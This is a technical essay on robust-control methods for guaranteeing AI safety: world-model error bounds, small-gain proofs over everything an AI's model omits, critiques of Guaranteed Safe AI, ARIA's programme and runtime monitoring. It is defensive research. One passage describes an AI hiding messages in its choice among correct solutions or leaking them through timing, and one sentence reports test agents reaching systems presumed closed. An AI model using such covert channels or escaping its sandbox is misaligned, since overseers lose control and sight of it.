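A monitor can predict the path that the plant would follow if the fallback took over now, instead of computing the fallback's safe set in advance. These predictions can be wrong when the model contains unknown parameters. In *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) tighten the safety conditions according to how sensitive the predicted path is to those parameters, and prove safety with limited actuators. Their proof covers only unknown parameters in known equations, so a neglected lag would need a separate bound.

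A suitable fallback may not exist. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) derives disturbance sizes beyond which no controller can keep a linear system within its limits. In the simplest case, xₖ₊₁ = 1.2xₖ + uₖ + wₖ, if the disturbance wₖ can always push slightly harder than the actuator input uₖ, it can drive the state past any limit.

Switching controllers is also risky, because the unmodeled dynamics continue from the state in which the previous controller left them. For example, if the robot with the half-second delay is approaching the wall at 2 metres a second when the monitor orders a stop, it travels another metre under the commands already sent.

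## Error bounds for discrete and learned world models

Engineers can write equations for the plants in the earlier sections, whose states consist of real numbers such as speed or distance. A world model for an AI may instead be a table of probabilities or a neural network, and its states may be symbols that cannot be added or scaled. Norms and gains then have no obvious meaning, so a proof that uses such a model needs another way to measure the model's error.

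### A chance of error at every step

Dalrymple and colleagues give the simplest bound in a footnote. Suppose a verifier has proved that an AI meets its specification for n steps relative to a world model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most e per step. The AI then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − e)ⁿ

For e = 0.001, this is 0.90 after 100 steps, 0.37 after 1,000 and 0.00005 after 10,000. At one step a second, 10,000 steps take less than three hours.

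A guarantee of 99% over a whole year at that pace requires e to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Testing can hardly establish an error rate that low. An engineer who sees no errors in N independent tests can be 95% confident that e is below about 3/N, so she needs roughly 300 error-free test steps for every step the guarantee covers, or about 300 years of testing at the same pace for the one-year guarantee.

The formula also holds only if e bounds the chance of an error at each step, given no earlier error. An average error rate isn't enough. Suppose the model fails at exactly one of 1,000 steps, and each step is equally likely to be that one. The error probability is 0.001 at every step, but the chance of completing all 1,000 without an error is zero, not the 0.37 the formula gives. If only the average rate is known, the probability of no error is at least 1 − ne.

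If the world model is probabilistic, e can be the *total variation distance* between the predicted and real distributions of the next state, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. We can run the model and plant side by side with shared random numbers so that, from the same state, they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − e. If the model stays safe for n steps with probability p, the plant does so with probability at least p − 1 + (1 − e)ⁿ. For p = 99.9%, e = 0.001 and 100 steps, this bound is 90.4%, and nearly all of the loss comes from the model error.

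### Errors that shrink or grow

The bound (1 − e)ⁿ treats every wrong prediction as a possible disaster, however small the mistake. When states have a distance between them, we can also ask whether a small mistake stays small. Let the real system follow f and the model f̂, and let e now limit the distance between their predictions from the same state. If the model brings any two states closer together by a factor r at each step, then

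‖f(x) − f̂(x̂)‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f̂(x)‖ + ‖f̂(x) − f̂(x̂)‖ ≤ e + r‖x − x̂‖

Starting from the same state, the error after n steps is at most e(1 + r + … + rⁿ⁻¹), which never exceeds e/(1 − r). With r = 0.9 and e = 1 millimetre, the prediction stays within a centimetre for ever. If the model instead stretches differences by L = 1.1, the limit is

e(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

which comes to 138 metres after 100 steps. Making that model ten times as accurate postpones any given large error by only 24 steps.

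Only the model has to contract, and the engineer can check that because the model is known. But e has to bound the model's error at every state the real system visits.

Restarting the prediction from an accurate measurement every ten steps keeps the error within 16 millimetres, even with L = 1.1.

A system may also amplify deviations at some steps and still contract on average. Suppose a deviation is multiplied by 1.2 with probability 0.2 and by 0.7 otherwise, independently at each step. Its mean square is then multiplied by 0.68 per step. *Small Gain Theorem-Based Robustness Analysis of Discrete-Time MJLSs with the Markov Chain* (2025) proves a small-gain theorem for linear systems whose coefficients jump at random in this way, under the same gain condition as the classical theorem.

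Contraction gives no protection against irreversible failure. Suppose a machine breaks down with probability 0.001 at each step, but its model omits breakdowns. If a broken machine returns to work with probability 0.1 per step, differences in probability shrink by a factor of r = 0.9 per step. By the formula, the long-run probability that the machine is broken is then at most 0.001/0.1 = 1%, and the true value is 0.99%. If breakdowns are permanent, r is 1, and the probability that the machine is broken after 1,000 steps is 63%. Even with repairs, the probability of at least one breakdown in those 1,000 steps is 63%, and many safety specifications concern this probability.

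### An uncertainty set for every state

A *Markov decision process* is a model with a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability distribution p(s′) over next states s′ for each state s and action a. A *robust* Markov decision process replaces each distribution with a set P(s, a) of distributions that might be correct, and the goal is to find the policy that does best in the worst case. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people in a similar way. The world model would list possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would have to check the specification against all of them.

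Let Vₖ(s) be the guaranteed probability of avoiding failure for k more steps. It is 0 in a failed state, V₀ is 1 everywhere else, and

Vₖ(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′)Vₖ₋₁(s′)

A computer can solve this recursion one step at a time because the sets are independent, meaning that the choice of p at one state doesn't restrict the choice at any other. The search for the worst model therefore splits into a small problem for each state and action. If the sets were linked, the worst choice at one state would depend on which choices it left available at other states, and the recursion would no longer be exact.

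The robust calculation can be pessimistic because it lets a fixed unknown change from step to step. Suppose a drone flies past twenty buildings in a steady wind from either the east or the west. Ten of the buildings each pose a 1% risk of a crash in an east wind only, and the other ten pose the same risk in a west wind only. Whichever way the wind blows, the drone gets through with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%. The robust calculation allows the wind to turn between buildings and gives 0.99²⁰, or 81.8%. The plain small-gain test loses accuracy in the same way when a single uncertain mass enters the equations in several places.

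Independence also lets the guarantee hold when the omitted part of the world reacts to past events, provided that its effect on each transition stays inside the set. The guarantee would therefore cover the drivers who responded to changes in a traffic forecast if the sets were wide enough to contain their reactions, though someone would still have to justify that width.

### A gain for systems that exchange symbols

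Tarraf, Megretski and Dahleh (2008), in *A Framework for Robust Stability of Systems Over Finite Alphabets*, carried the small-gain theorem over to systems whose inputs and outputs are symbols from finite sets, such as "pump" and "drain". Since symbols have no norm, the designer assigns a number a(z) to each input symbol and b(w) to each output symbol. The gain is the smallest γ for which

Σ (γa(z) − b(w)), summed over steps 0 to T,

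never falls below some fixed limit, however large T becomes.

In *A Control-Oriented Notion of Finite State Approximation*, Tarraf (2011) uses this to split a plant into a finite-state machine, which serves as the nominal model, and an error system Δ, which serves as the uncertainty block. In her example, w is 1 whenever the machine mispredicts the plant's sensor reading and 0 otherwise, with b(w) = w and a(z) = 1. The gain of Δ then bounds the long-run fraction of wrong predictions.

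The proof only needs two sums. Let v be 1 at every step where the system misses its target and 0 elsewhere. Suppose that the machine and its controller together satisfy

Σ (τb(w) − v − τγa(z)) ≥ −C₁

for some positive τ, and that Δ satisfies

Σ (γa(z) − b(w)) ≥ −C₂

Multiplying the second line by τ and adding it to the first cancels everything except v, so there are at most C₁ + τC₂ bad steps. Integral quadratic constraints combine in the same way.

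Limiting bad steps to a finite number is a reasonable goal for stability, but a single bad step may be a crash. If the designer keeps v at 1 forever after a crash, the bound rules out crashes completely. The first inequality then becomes much harder to meet, because it fails if any finite number of wrong predictions can cause a crash.

Tarraf's plant is a water tank 30 centimetres high, with a sensor that shows only whether the level is above or below 15 centimetres. The controller has to bring the level to between 22.5 and 25 centimetres and hold it there, although the sensor gives the same reading throughout that range. With the tank divided into 6 or 12 intervals, the design failed. The bound on the gain of Δ was 1, which allows a wrong prediction at every step. With 24 intervals, the bound dropped to 0, so the machine predicts every reading correctly after a start-up period. A controller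 with 190 states then succeeded.

Each of the 24 intervals is 1.25 centimetres high, which is exactly how far the pump moves the water level in one sampling period. This match probably explains the sudden improvement, and a slightly weaker pump would break it. Tarraf could calculate the gain because she knew the tank's equations, so Δ contained only the error from dividing the level into intervals. The gain for a leak that nobody had modeled could not be calculated from those equations and would have to be obtained another way.

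### A disturbance inside a learned model

Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, estimate the size of a neural world model's uncertainty set from data. In one task, a robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The robot can't observe how slippery the spatula is, and the same movement may serve the egg or flip it over. The world model compresses camera images into a *latent state* z, a list of numbers with no direct physical meaning, and predicts a probability distribution p for the next one. Hidden factors such as oil appear only as extra spread in p.

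The usual approach would allow any disturbance up to a certain size, but distance between latent states says little about physical plausibility. Seo and Bajcsy instead allow every distribution q whose *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from p is at most ε:

Σ q(z) log(q(z)/p(z)) ≤ ε

They chose this measure because the world model's training already minimises it. For two normal distributions with the same spread, the divergence is m²/2 when their means are m standard deviations apart, so a ball of radius 2 lets the predicted mean move by up to two standard deviations. An outcome with probability 0.001 under p can become certain only if the radius ε is at least 6.9. An outcome with probability zero remains impossible however large the ball is, which is a serious restriction for unmodeled dynamics. Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that the method cannot recover outcomes that the world model has not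 learned to represent.

The ball also includes too many distributions. A learned model may give high probability to latent states that match no physical situation, and a worst-case search will find them. A second network therefore scores how far a latent state is from the training data, and q may put at most a small probability α on states whose score exceeds a threshold.

*Conformal prediction* sets both thresholds. For the KL ball, Seo and Bajcsy take n held-out trajectories and record the largest divergence between prediction and observation in each. They set ε to the k-th smallest of these n values, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If a new trajectory is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, its largest divergence is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 values. So all of its steps stay inside the ball with probability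 at least 1 − α.

Each trajectory counts as a single case, so there is no need to multiply probabilities across its steps. They do have to be multiplied across trajectories when the robot repeats the task. With 99% coverage per trajectory, the chance that 100 independent trajectories all stay inside the error bound is about 37%.

The number of calibration runs also matters. The egg task had 50, which cannot support coverage above 50/51, or 98%, averaged over possible calibration sets. By the formula that Seo and Bajcsy give for a particular set, one set in twenty would leave the actual coverage below about 94%.

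### From the uncertainty set to a safety filter

Seo and Bajcsy use the set in a safety filter. A function ℓ(z) is positive for acceptable states and negative for failures, and the filter computes a safety value

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of min over q of E[V(z′)]}

where E is the average over the next state z′. The filter overrides an action when its value is zero or less. If the set contains the real latent dynamics, V never overestimates safety. Since nobody can solve the equation exactly for a latent space with around a thousand dimensions, they train one network to choose actions and another to choose the worst q. The second network pays a penalty for leaving the set but can still leave it, and nothing guarantees that the training finds the true worst case.

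The training also discounts the future by a factor γ, which makes the calculation converge even if the world itself doesn't contract. The discount has a side effect. Suppose that ℓ is 1 until an unavoidable failure k steps ahead, where it becomes −1. The discounted value today is then

1 − 2γᵏ

With γ = 0.95, which they used in one simulation, this is positive for every k ≥ 14, so the filter would not yet react. With γ = 0.9999, the final setting for the egg task, the filter would react about 6,900 steps ahead. However, at that setting their bound on how much the value can vary within the KL ball, γ/(1 − γ) times √(2ε), is useless unless ε is below about 2 × 10⁻⁸, because all values lie between −1 and 1.

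A simulation of a car that must avoid a circular obstacle tests the filter against a known answer. In one version a hidden disturbance randomly reverses the steering, and in the other it pushes the car sideways or along its path. With a filter that used the model's average prediction, the failure rate was 11.4% in the first version and 21.8% in the second. The robust filter reduced these rates to 3.8% and 2.1%. The table shows how the filter's errors depend on the uncertainty set. The first number in each pair is the share of unsafe states that the filter missed, and the second is the share of safe states that it rejected.

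| Uncertainty set | Reversed steering | Position disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| As calibrated | 4.6% / 3.7% | 6.6% / 2.3% |
| Half the KL radius | 13.6% / 1.1% | 27.1% / 0.1% |
| Twice the KL radius | 2.2% / 12.6% | 0.7% / 73.3% |
| No exclusion of implausible states | 0.1% / 38.1% | 0.0% / 75.9% |

An engineer who doubled the radius to be safe would therefore have rejected almost three quarters of the safe states in the second version.

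In a harder simulation, a robot arm tilted one block so that another slid off it onto a third. Seo and Bajcsy replayed 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 combinations of mass, friction and bounciness. The filter reduced failures from 47% to 11%, but success rose only from 33% to 34%. The remaining runs timed out, so in this test the filter mostly turned failures into timeouts. When a learned policy controlled the arm, the filter raised success from 44% to 73%.

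On the real arm, filtering reduced the failure rate in the egg task from 44% to 13%. In another experiment, the robot compared eight candidate action sequences by their worst plausible outcomes and carried out the best, which raised the success rate from 35% (7 of 20 trials) to 70% (14 of 20). If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large in either direction would appear about 6% of the time. The car and block results come from far more runs and are stronger evidence that the approach works.

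### When the policy changes

Conformal coverage holds for trajectories like those in the calibration set, but a safety filter changes what the robot does and can therefore produce different trajectories. Seo and Bajcsy note that their guarantee holds on average over the calibration distribution, not for each situation separately. They add that it may weaken as the search for bad outcomes moves the imagined trajectories away from that distribution.

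*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a delivery robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor of a warehouse and then finds a shortcut. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but its training data did not include the forklifts there. Suppose 1% of the calibration trajectories used the shortcut and the model was badly wrong in all of them. The calibrated set could still have 99% coverage. If a new policy then takes the shortcut half the time, coverage drops to about 50%, even though the calibration was done correctly.

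A general bound limits this loss, but only weakly. If the new policy makes every possible trajectory at most k times as likely as before, the chance of leaving the set is at most kα. A policy that makes each action at most 10% more likely can make a sequence of 100 actions 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,781, times as likely. With α = 1%, kα is then about 138, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1.

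*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose eight actions are equally good and the model's errors in scoring them are independent and normally distributed. The highest-scoring action is then overrated by 1.4 standard deviations on average, or by 3.2 if there are 1,000 actions. An error rate measured on typical actions is therefore too low for the actions a planner selects.

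The environment may change along with the policy. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people might drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once used to them, which would undermine a safety record from earlier tests. The limit kα doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the same actions still have the same consequences.

Delgrange argues that estimates of model error should be local and that the agent should update them as it collects data. The verifier would treat the shortcut as uncertified until enough data exists. He also points to *safe policy improvement*, which keeps every model consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it improves on the current one under all of them. This deals with the change of policy directly, because a policy that depends on unexplored parts of the world fails under at least one of the remaining models. But these methods need a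 lot of data and work mainly for small models that fit in a table. For large neural models, Delgrange reports comparable theorems but no practical algorithm that uses the world model to choose actions.

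## Can everything outside an AI's world model be one bounded block?

Robust control suggests an ambitious way to deal with whatever an AI's world model omits. One could treat the verified AI and its world model as the known part M, put the rest of the world into the uncertainty block Δ, and look for a proof that holds for every Δ below a certain size. Nobody would have to describe what is inside Δ, so the proof would be no longer if Δ contained millions of people with long memories than if it contained only a throttle lag.

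### The proposal at its strongest

Suppose that an AI sets the electricity price for a region. The normal price is 10 pence per unit, and the AI changes it when demand differs from the world model's forecast. Let w be the forecast error in megawatts and z the change in price in pence. The AI changes the price by at most 0.02 pence per megawatt of error, so M has a gain of 0.02 from w to z. The world model already includes the usual response to a price change. Δ stands for every other response, which we assume adds at most γ megawatts per penny, and disturbances such as the weather add up to 50 megawatts. If we measure signals by their peaks,

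|w| ≤ 50 + γ|z|  and  |z| ≤ 0.02|w|

and therefore, as long as 0.02γ is below 1,

|w| ≤ 50/(1 − 0.02γ)

If the region keeps 200 megawatts in reserve, any omitted response of up to 37.5 megawatts per penny is harmless, whatever causes it.

A nominal model combined with every allowed Δ is the kind of conservative over-approximation that Dalrymple and colleagues ask for. They would list people's possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities (*nondeterminism*), because a readable, highly accurate model of human behaviour would be an artificial general intelligence. They would also let one system combine rigorous models of its sensors with looser models of society.

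However, they don't measure the omitted part by its gain. Perrier comes closer in *Out of Control* (2025). He divides an AI system and its surroundings into ten layers, from hardware to society, and suggests describing the links between layers by guaranteed input–output gains, among other bounds. He also recommends H-infinity methods for bounded model errors. But for the link between a model's training and its behaviour, he suggests LQG, which Doyle showed has no guaranteed margins. Ammann draws on control theory more loosely in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the revised thesis of a British research programme. She lists barrier functions and similar certificates among the evidence that a system is safe, but gives no gain bound on the outside world.

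Putting the whole outside world into one block is therefore an inference from robust control, and so are the numerical examples and any judgments below that have no named source. A proof of this kind would depend on five premises:

1. The diagram includes every port between M and the outside.
2. The outside has finite gain.
3. The product of the gains is below 1 for a block large enough to be credible, and the resulting bound is still useful.
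4. Harm shows up in a modeled variable or at a port.
5. The bound on Δ survives optimisation and changes of policy.

### Ports missing from the diagram

Suppose the pricing AI also writes a daily explanation, which newspapers quote. A warning about shortages might make people charge their cars early. This would raise demand without any change in price, so no bound on how demand responds to price would cover it.

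Other missing ports are physical. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. In one well-known attack, a program reads a row of memory so often that bits change in neighbouring rows. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover. Engineers verified that some of its software would not fail because of its own bugs, but the proof did not cover a short circuit, a defective transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes about a fifth of the risk to programming. Removing that fifth would lower the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

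In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents under test had reached outside systems that the developers had presumed closed to them.

One reply is to limit how much information can pass through the ports. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), which defends the approach, considers an AI that hides messages in correct solutions. If a task has 1,000 acceptable solutions, the choice among them can carry almost 10 bits. Ammann proposes that the verifier also prove that the solution is unique, so that the AI can only give it or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A commenter points out that an AI could still leak information through the time or energy it takes to answer. Limiting information also doesn't limit physical effects, since a single bit can decide whether a dam opens its gates. Ammann also restricts the approach to AIs that can't discover and exploit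 new physical principles. An AI that could might find ports that nobody knew existed.

Alternatively, the designer could connect Δ to every variable in the model, so that no path between modeled variables is missing, though variables outside the model would still be left out. But adding ports can shrink the Δ that the small-gain test allows. If M passes a signal from each of n ports to each of the n ports with strength 0.05, its largest singular value is 0.05n. The test then allows any full block smaller than 2 with ten ports, but only blocks smaller than 0.2 with a hundred. The structured singular value could allow larger blocks, but only if the designer knows which connections don't exist.

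### Thresholds, imitation and slow responses

Even with every port in place, the outside may react far more strongly than anyone assumed. Suppose 50,000 households have set their 7-kilowatt car chargers to start when the price falls below 9.8 pence. Cutting the price from 10 pence by slightly more than 0.2 pence then adds 350 megawatts of demand, or about 1,750 megawatts per penny. This makes the product of the gains 35, far above the small-gain limit of 1. Treating the jump as a disturbance of fixed size doesn't help, because 350 and 50 megawatts together exceed the reserve. The nonlinear small-gain theorem would allow a proof limited to price changes below 0.2 pence, but the weather alone can require a change of a penny.

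However, the system outside the model can sometimes be redesigned. If the households' thresholds were spread evenly between 5 and 15 pence, each penny would switch only 5,000 chargers. The response would be 35 megawatts per penny, giving a gain product of 0.7 and a largest forecast error of 167 megawatts, which is within the reserve. A regulator could therefore require chargers to use random thresholds.

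Imitation is harder to limit. Suppose each person who adopts a new habit leads R others to do so on average. If R is less than 1, one initial adopter produces 1/(1 − R) adopters in total, which is 10 for R = 0.9 and 20 for R = 0.95. If R is 1 or more, adoption can spread through the whole population. The gain is still finite because the population is, but a limit of ten million adopters per initial adopter is too large to be useful in a proof.

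In markets, the effect of a brief signal may grow instead of dying away. A firm that receives an extra £100 and reinvests it at 5% a year has an extra £163 after ten years and about £13,150 after a hundred. No finite gain bounds this growth over unlimited time. The gain is finite if the guarantee has an end date, and Ammann's response cites a proposal by Dalrymple et al. to deploy an AI for a limited period and shut it down unless it passes verification again. Shutting the AI down after ten years would not remove the firm's extra £163.

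Slow responses undermine the usual defence against neglected dynamics, which is to make the loop gain roll off at high frequencies. People form habits, and firms relocate, over months or years. If such a response has the form c/(Ts + 1) with T = 2 years, its gain is about c/4,600 for a price pattern that repeats every day, but c for a permanent change. Using roll-off here would mean removing the AI's lasting influence, which may be the reason for having the AI. Where feedback is strong, the small-gain test also fails if nobody knows whether a policy's long-run effect is positive or negative.

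This response is slow, which leaves time to notice a problem and correct it. But a three-month trial would show only 12% of its eventual effect, and a correction would take effect just as slowly.

### When the block is so large that the proof is empty

The table shows how the largest possible forecast error depends on the assumed size of the omitted response.

| Omitted response (MW per penny) | Gain product | Largest forecast error (MW) |
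|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 83 |
| 35 | 0.7 | 167 |
| 37.5 | 0.75 | 200 |
| 45 | 0.9 | 500 |
| 50 | 1 | no limit |

The guarantee loses its practical value above 37.5 megawatts per penny, although the theorem gives a finite bound up to 50. The operator can enlarge the allowed block by making the AI less responsive. If the AI halves its price changes, the useful limit rises to 75, and an AI that never changes the price passes with any Δ. Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of world models has a similar extreme. Its highest level has no world model, only specifications that hold in every possible world. They note that without a world model, a verifier can check what the AI outputs for a given input but not what happens as a result.

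It is unclear whether a bound can be both true and informative. In a comment on Ammann's response, a participant in the workshop where the original paper was drafted calls the claim that such over-approximations are feasible "risible". In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that biology is too poorly understood for proofs about which DNA is dangerous. He says the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown.

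Ammann's best counterexample also comes from biology. She argues that checking every protein of a virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, and showing that no pair lets the virus enter, is enough to guarantee that it can't infect people, without predicting the course of a disease. This test is conservative, since it would reject some useful gene therapies, but it would still permit a great deal. It assumes that the list of surface proteins and the model of their interactions are sound, and it doesn't cover other routes to harm, such as a toxin that kills a cell without entering it.

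Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the original paper, proposes a narrower proof in a comment on the same post. A safety board would approve a list of DNA sequences, and the proof would only have to show that a synthesis machine can't make any others. This seems much more achievable, because the board decides what is harmful.

Ammann also mentions a table-tennis robot trained in simulation. Its developers used a simple model of the contact between ball and rubber, with three extra springs, and it was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. But she acknowledges that this model has no certified error bound. A safety proof would need one to limit how badly the model can fail.

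### Harm inside the block

A small-gain proof limits the signals inside M and at the ports, but it may not limit what happens inside Δ. Suppose the world model predicts that raising the price by a penny will cut demand by 10 megawatts because people will postpone their laundry. Demand does fall by 10 megawatts, but the actual reason is that 10,000 households have each turned off a one-kilowatt heater. The forecast error is zero, so the model looks perfect even though people are cold.

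Wang and colleagues describe the same danger in learned world models. Two histories can lead to the same reward predictions but differ in a variable that matters for safety, so a model that learns only what its task requires may discard that variable.

Designers can add indoor temperature to the model and measure it. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to be detailed enough to express the safety specification, which rules out this mistake once the specification mentions cold homes. They also acknowledge that some harms depend on facts that are hard to obtain. Even with a perfect model of physics, designers can't predict whether a molecule is toxic without information about human cells. If they use a measurable proxy for harm instead, the proxy may stop tracking real harm once an AI optimises for it.

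It can be easier to define harm for a whole system than for its parts. Dalrymple and his co-authors credit this idea to work by Sanjit Seshia and others. Nobody has a formal definition of correctly recognising a pedestrian, for example, but a collision is easy to define, and it happens at the boundary of the car.

Another option is to limit the AI's influence. If harm never exceeds κ|z|, small price changes can only do small harm. But κ is another gain of the outside world, and thresholds can make it large too. For example, a household may turn off its heating when a half-penny rise pushes the price past what it can afford.

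### Optimisation and changes of policy

A gain bound that holds for every possible input doesn't depend on the controller. If the outside responds with at most 20 megawatts per penny to every possible sequence of prices, retraining the AI can't make that bound false. Retraining changes only the gain of M. A new policy that reacts twice as strongly would raise the gain product from 0.4 to 0.8 and the largest forecast error from 83 to 250 megawatts, which is more than the reserve. The operator therefore has to repeat the calculation after every update, but doesn't have to repeat the study of households.

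In practice the bound usually comes from data, which can refute a bound but can't confirm one without further assumptions. The bound then reflects only the prices that somebody has tried. An optimiser might calculate that demand would fall most after two sharp price rises an hour apart, a pattern no human operator has used. Delgrange's example of the untested warehouse shortcut is similar. Dalrymple and colleagues say designers should assume that such shifts away from past conditions will happen, because powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations.

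Limiting the AI's outputs helps a good deal. If an independent device keeps prices between 8 and 12 pence and limits how fast they change, engineers can test that range thoroughly and the optimiser can't leave it.

The outside may also change, for example if traders write software that learns the AI's pricing rule and exploits it. Δ then contains a learner, and standard adaptation laws have infinite gain. Attackers are even harder to bound, because their actions needn't be proportional to anything the AI does. Someone who takes control of 50,000 chargers can add 350 megawatts of demand whatever price the AI sets. Omohundro accepts that a security proof needs a model of the adversary and the channels it can use.

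### Is the world too complex to model?

Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, that the most serious AI threats are too complex to model, and that the data needed to initialize the models will be unavailable. He notes that in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to store a map of a millionth of a human brain, so at that rate a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

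Dalrymple and colleagues had already given three replies to the charge that the world is too complex:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, and the guarantee becomes weaker accordingly.
- An AI that can carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible.
- Every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

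Robust control supports the first reply. A small-gain proof uses only a bound on the size of Δ, however complex Δ is. A bound on the combined response of 36 trillion cells would therefore be enough, without simulating them, but someone would still have to justify the bound.

The second reply seems weaker. An AI could accurately predict the effects of one harmful plan even if nobody can bound the effects of all plans, which a safety proof would require. An AI can also cause harm by accident, without an accurate model.

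The third reply is correct, but an explicit assumption may still be false.

Ammann's response to Dickson distinguishes accuracy from exactness. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without giving the exact temperature, and it doesn't need complete data about the starting state. Feedback strengthens her case, because the starting state of a stable loop matters less over time. This doesn't help with systems that amplify small differences, and she concedes that the approach suits well-understood domains not dominated by chaos.

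Dickson also says the approach promises a 0% failure rate. Martinez Suñe objects, in a comment on Dickson's post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that a specification can instead limit the probability of harm. A gain bound would then need a stated confidence that it holds. If engineers are 99% confident that everything outside the model responds with at most 37.5 megawatts per penny, and the proof covers only that case, they can promise at most a 99% probability of safety on that evidence. Another commenter objects that Dickson attacks a much broader claim than the one in the paper, which proposed DNA synthesisers that can't make certain known pathogens. Dickson seems right about the broad claims, but his arguments don't seem to rule out narrower ones.

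Two of Dickson's objections concern practice more than theory. He expects AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models and specifications. Ammann partly agrees in the 2026 thesis, where she writes that as verification grows, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and the assumptions around them. The limit on Δ is one of those assumptions, and a faster theorem prover does not help justify it. Dickson also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, but the hardware itself would have to be trustworthy.

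### Monitoring the assumptions

If nobody can prove an assumption in advance, a monitor may be able to check it during operation. Seshia is also a co-author of the original paper, which calls for connecting formal methods at design time with assurance at run time. In its example of a self-driving car, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold and trigger a backup system if they don't.

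For the pricing AI, the monitor could carry out model invalidation continuously by checking the inequality |w| ≤ 50 + 35|z| directly. If the price has moved by 2 pence, a forecast error of 130 megawatts exceeds the limit of 120, and the operator can return to a fixed price.

Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee is conditional and a monitor adds evidence about whether the condition holds. The workshop participant who called the over-approximations "risible" likes monitoring but overlooks this, and thinks a real guarantee would make it pointless. However, a monitor can only measure instrumented ports, and it may detect a violation after the damage is done. If a response takes two years to develop, the early violations may be too small to distinguish from noise.

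### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas, Safeguarded AI, has changed direction. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, is spending £59 million on the programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The programme originally aimed to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids and supply chains, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. Ammann, who succeeded David Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement had become less likely.

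ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme now concentrates on tools for modeling and verification, and on cybersecurity. According to its web page, *Safeguarded AI*, eight security projects share £22 million, and ARIA has dropped a planned call for applications that combine software with physical systems. Earlier projects of that kind, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, are running to completion. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), the programme's leadership said it also stopped a planned machine-learning phase because it expected new AI models to acquire most of the necessary capabilities anyway.

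ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, so the change isn't evidence that modeling the outside world failed. But the premises about ports and harm are easier to satisfy in cybersecurity, because software has explicit interfaces and many failures are visible in the code's behaviour. The grid and supply-chain projects would have tested more directly whether anyone can bound the response of people and markets. The planned modeling language still includes *Knightian uncertainty*, which is uncertainty without assigned probabilities. An unknown block of bounded size is one example.

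### Tuning a machine and advising a government

In one example, an AI adjusts a car's cruise control only by proposing a new value of the controller gain K after each trip, while the car is parked. Its world model is ẏ = −0.1y + bu, and Δ covers two neglected lags of equal length, each up to half a second. The small-gain test certifies every positive bK up to 4.40. The true limit for half-second lags is 4.41, so the test is only slightly conservative.

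All five premises are plausible here. The AI has one output, which a simple device can check. Physics and testing put a bound on the throttle's response, and the throttle doesn't adapt to the AI's behavior. The specification concerns speed, which the car measures. The AI can be a black box that changes every week, because any K it proposes has to pass the same test. The remaining risks are ordinary engineering ones, such as a third lag that nobody found, or a driver who raises the desired speed whenever the car feels sluggish.

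If an AI advises a finance ministry, its words reach officials, then journalists, investors and other governments, some of which may use the same AI. Any list of these ports is likely to be incomplete. Investors and voters react when thresholds are crossed and imitate one another, and the most important effects can take years. Some of the harm, such as a gradual loss of trust in public institutions, may not appear in any economic variable.

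Even a single well-understood loop can have a gain too close to 1. Suppose that the AI forecasts inflation, that firms pass on a share p of any rise in the forecast to their prices, and that the next forecast follows those prices. An outside shock of one percentage point then grows to 1/(1 − p) points, which is 5 points for p = 0.8 and 10 for p = 0.9. At p = 1 it grows without bound. A study that placed p between 0.8 and 1 might be good social science, but it wouldn't support any bound on the total effect.

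Ammann considers the approach poorly suited to chatbots, and to problems that depend on what individual people do unless their behaviour averages out over large numbers. She suggests building many narrow applications instead, which together could cover a wide range of tasks. For example, an adviser that recommends only how much reserve power to buy is much closer to the pricing AI than to a general counsellor.

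But narrow systems that share an outside world can form loops that none of their separate proofs include. Suppose one AI sets electricity prices and another sets gas prices, each with a gain product of 0.6 through its own customers. If higher gas prices move people to electric heating and higher electricity prices move them back, each AI's loop also feeds the other, say with a gain of 0.5. The matrix of gains has rows (0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.6), and its largest eigenvalue is 1.1. Because this is above 1, the two AIs together fail the small-gain test, although each passes it alone.
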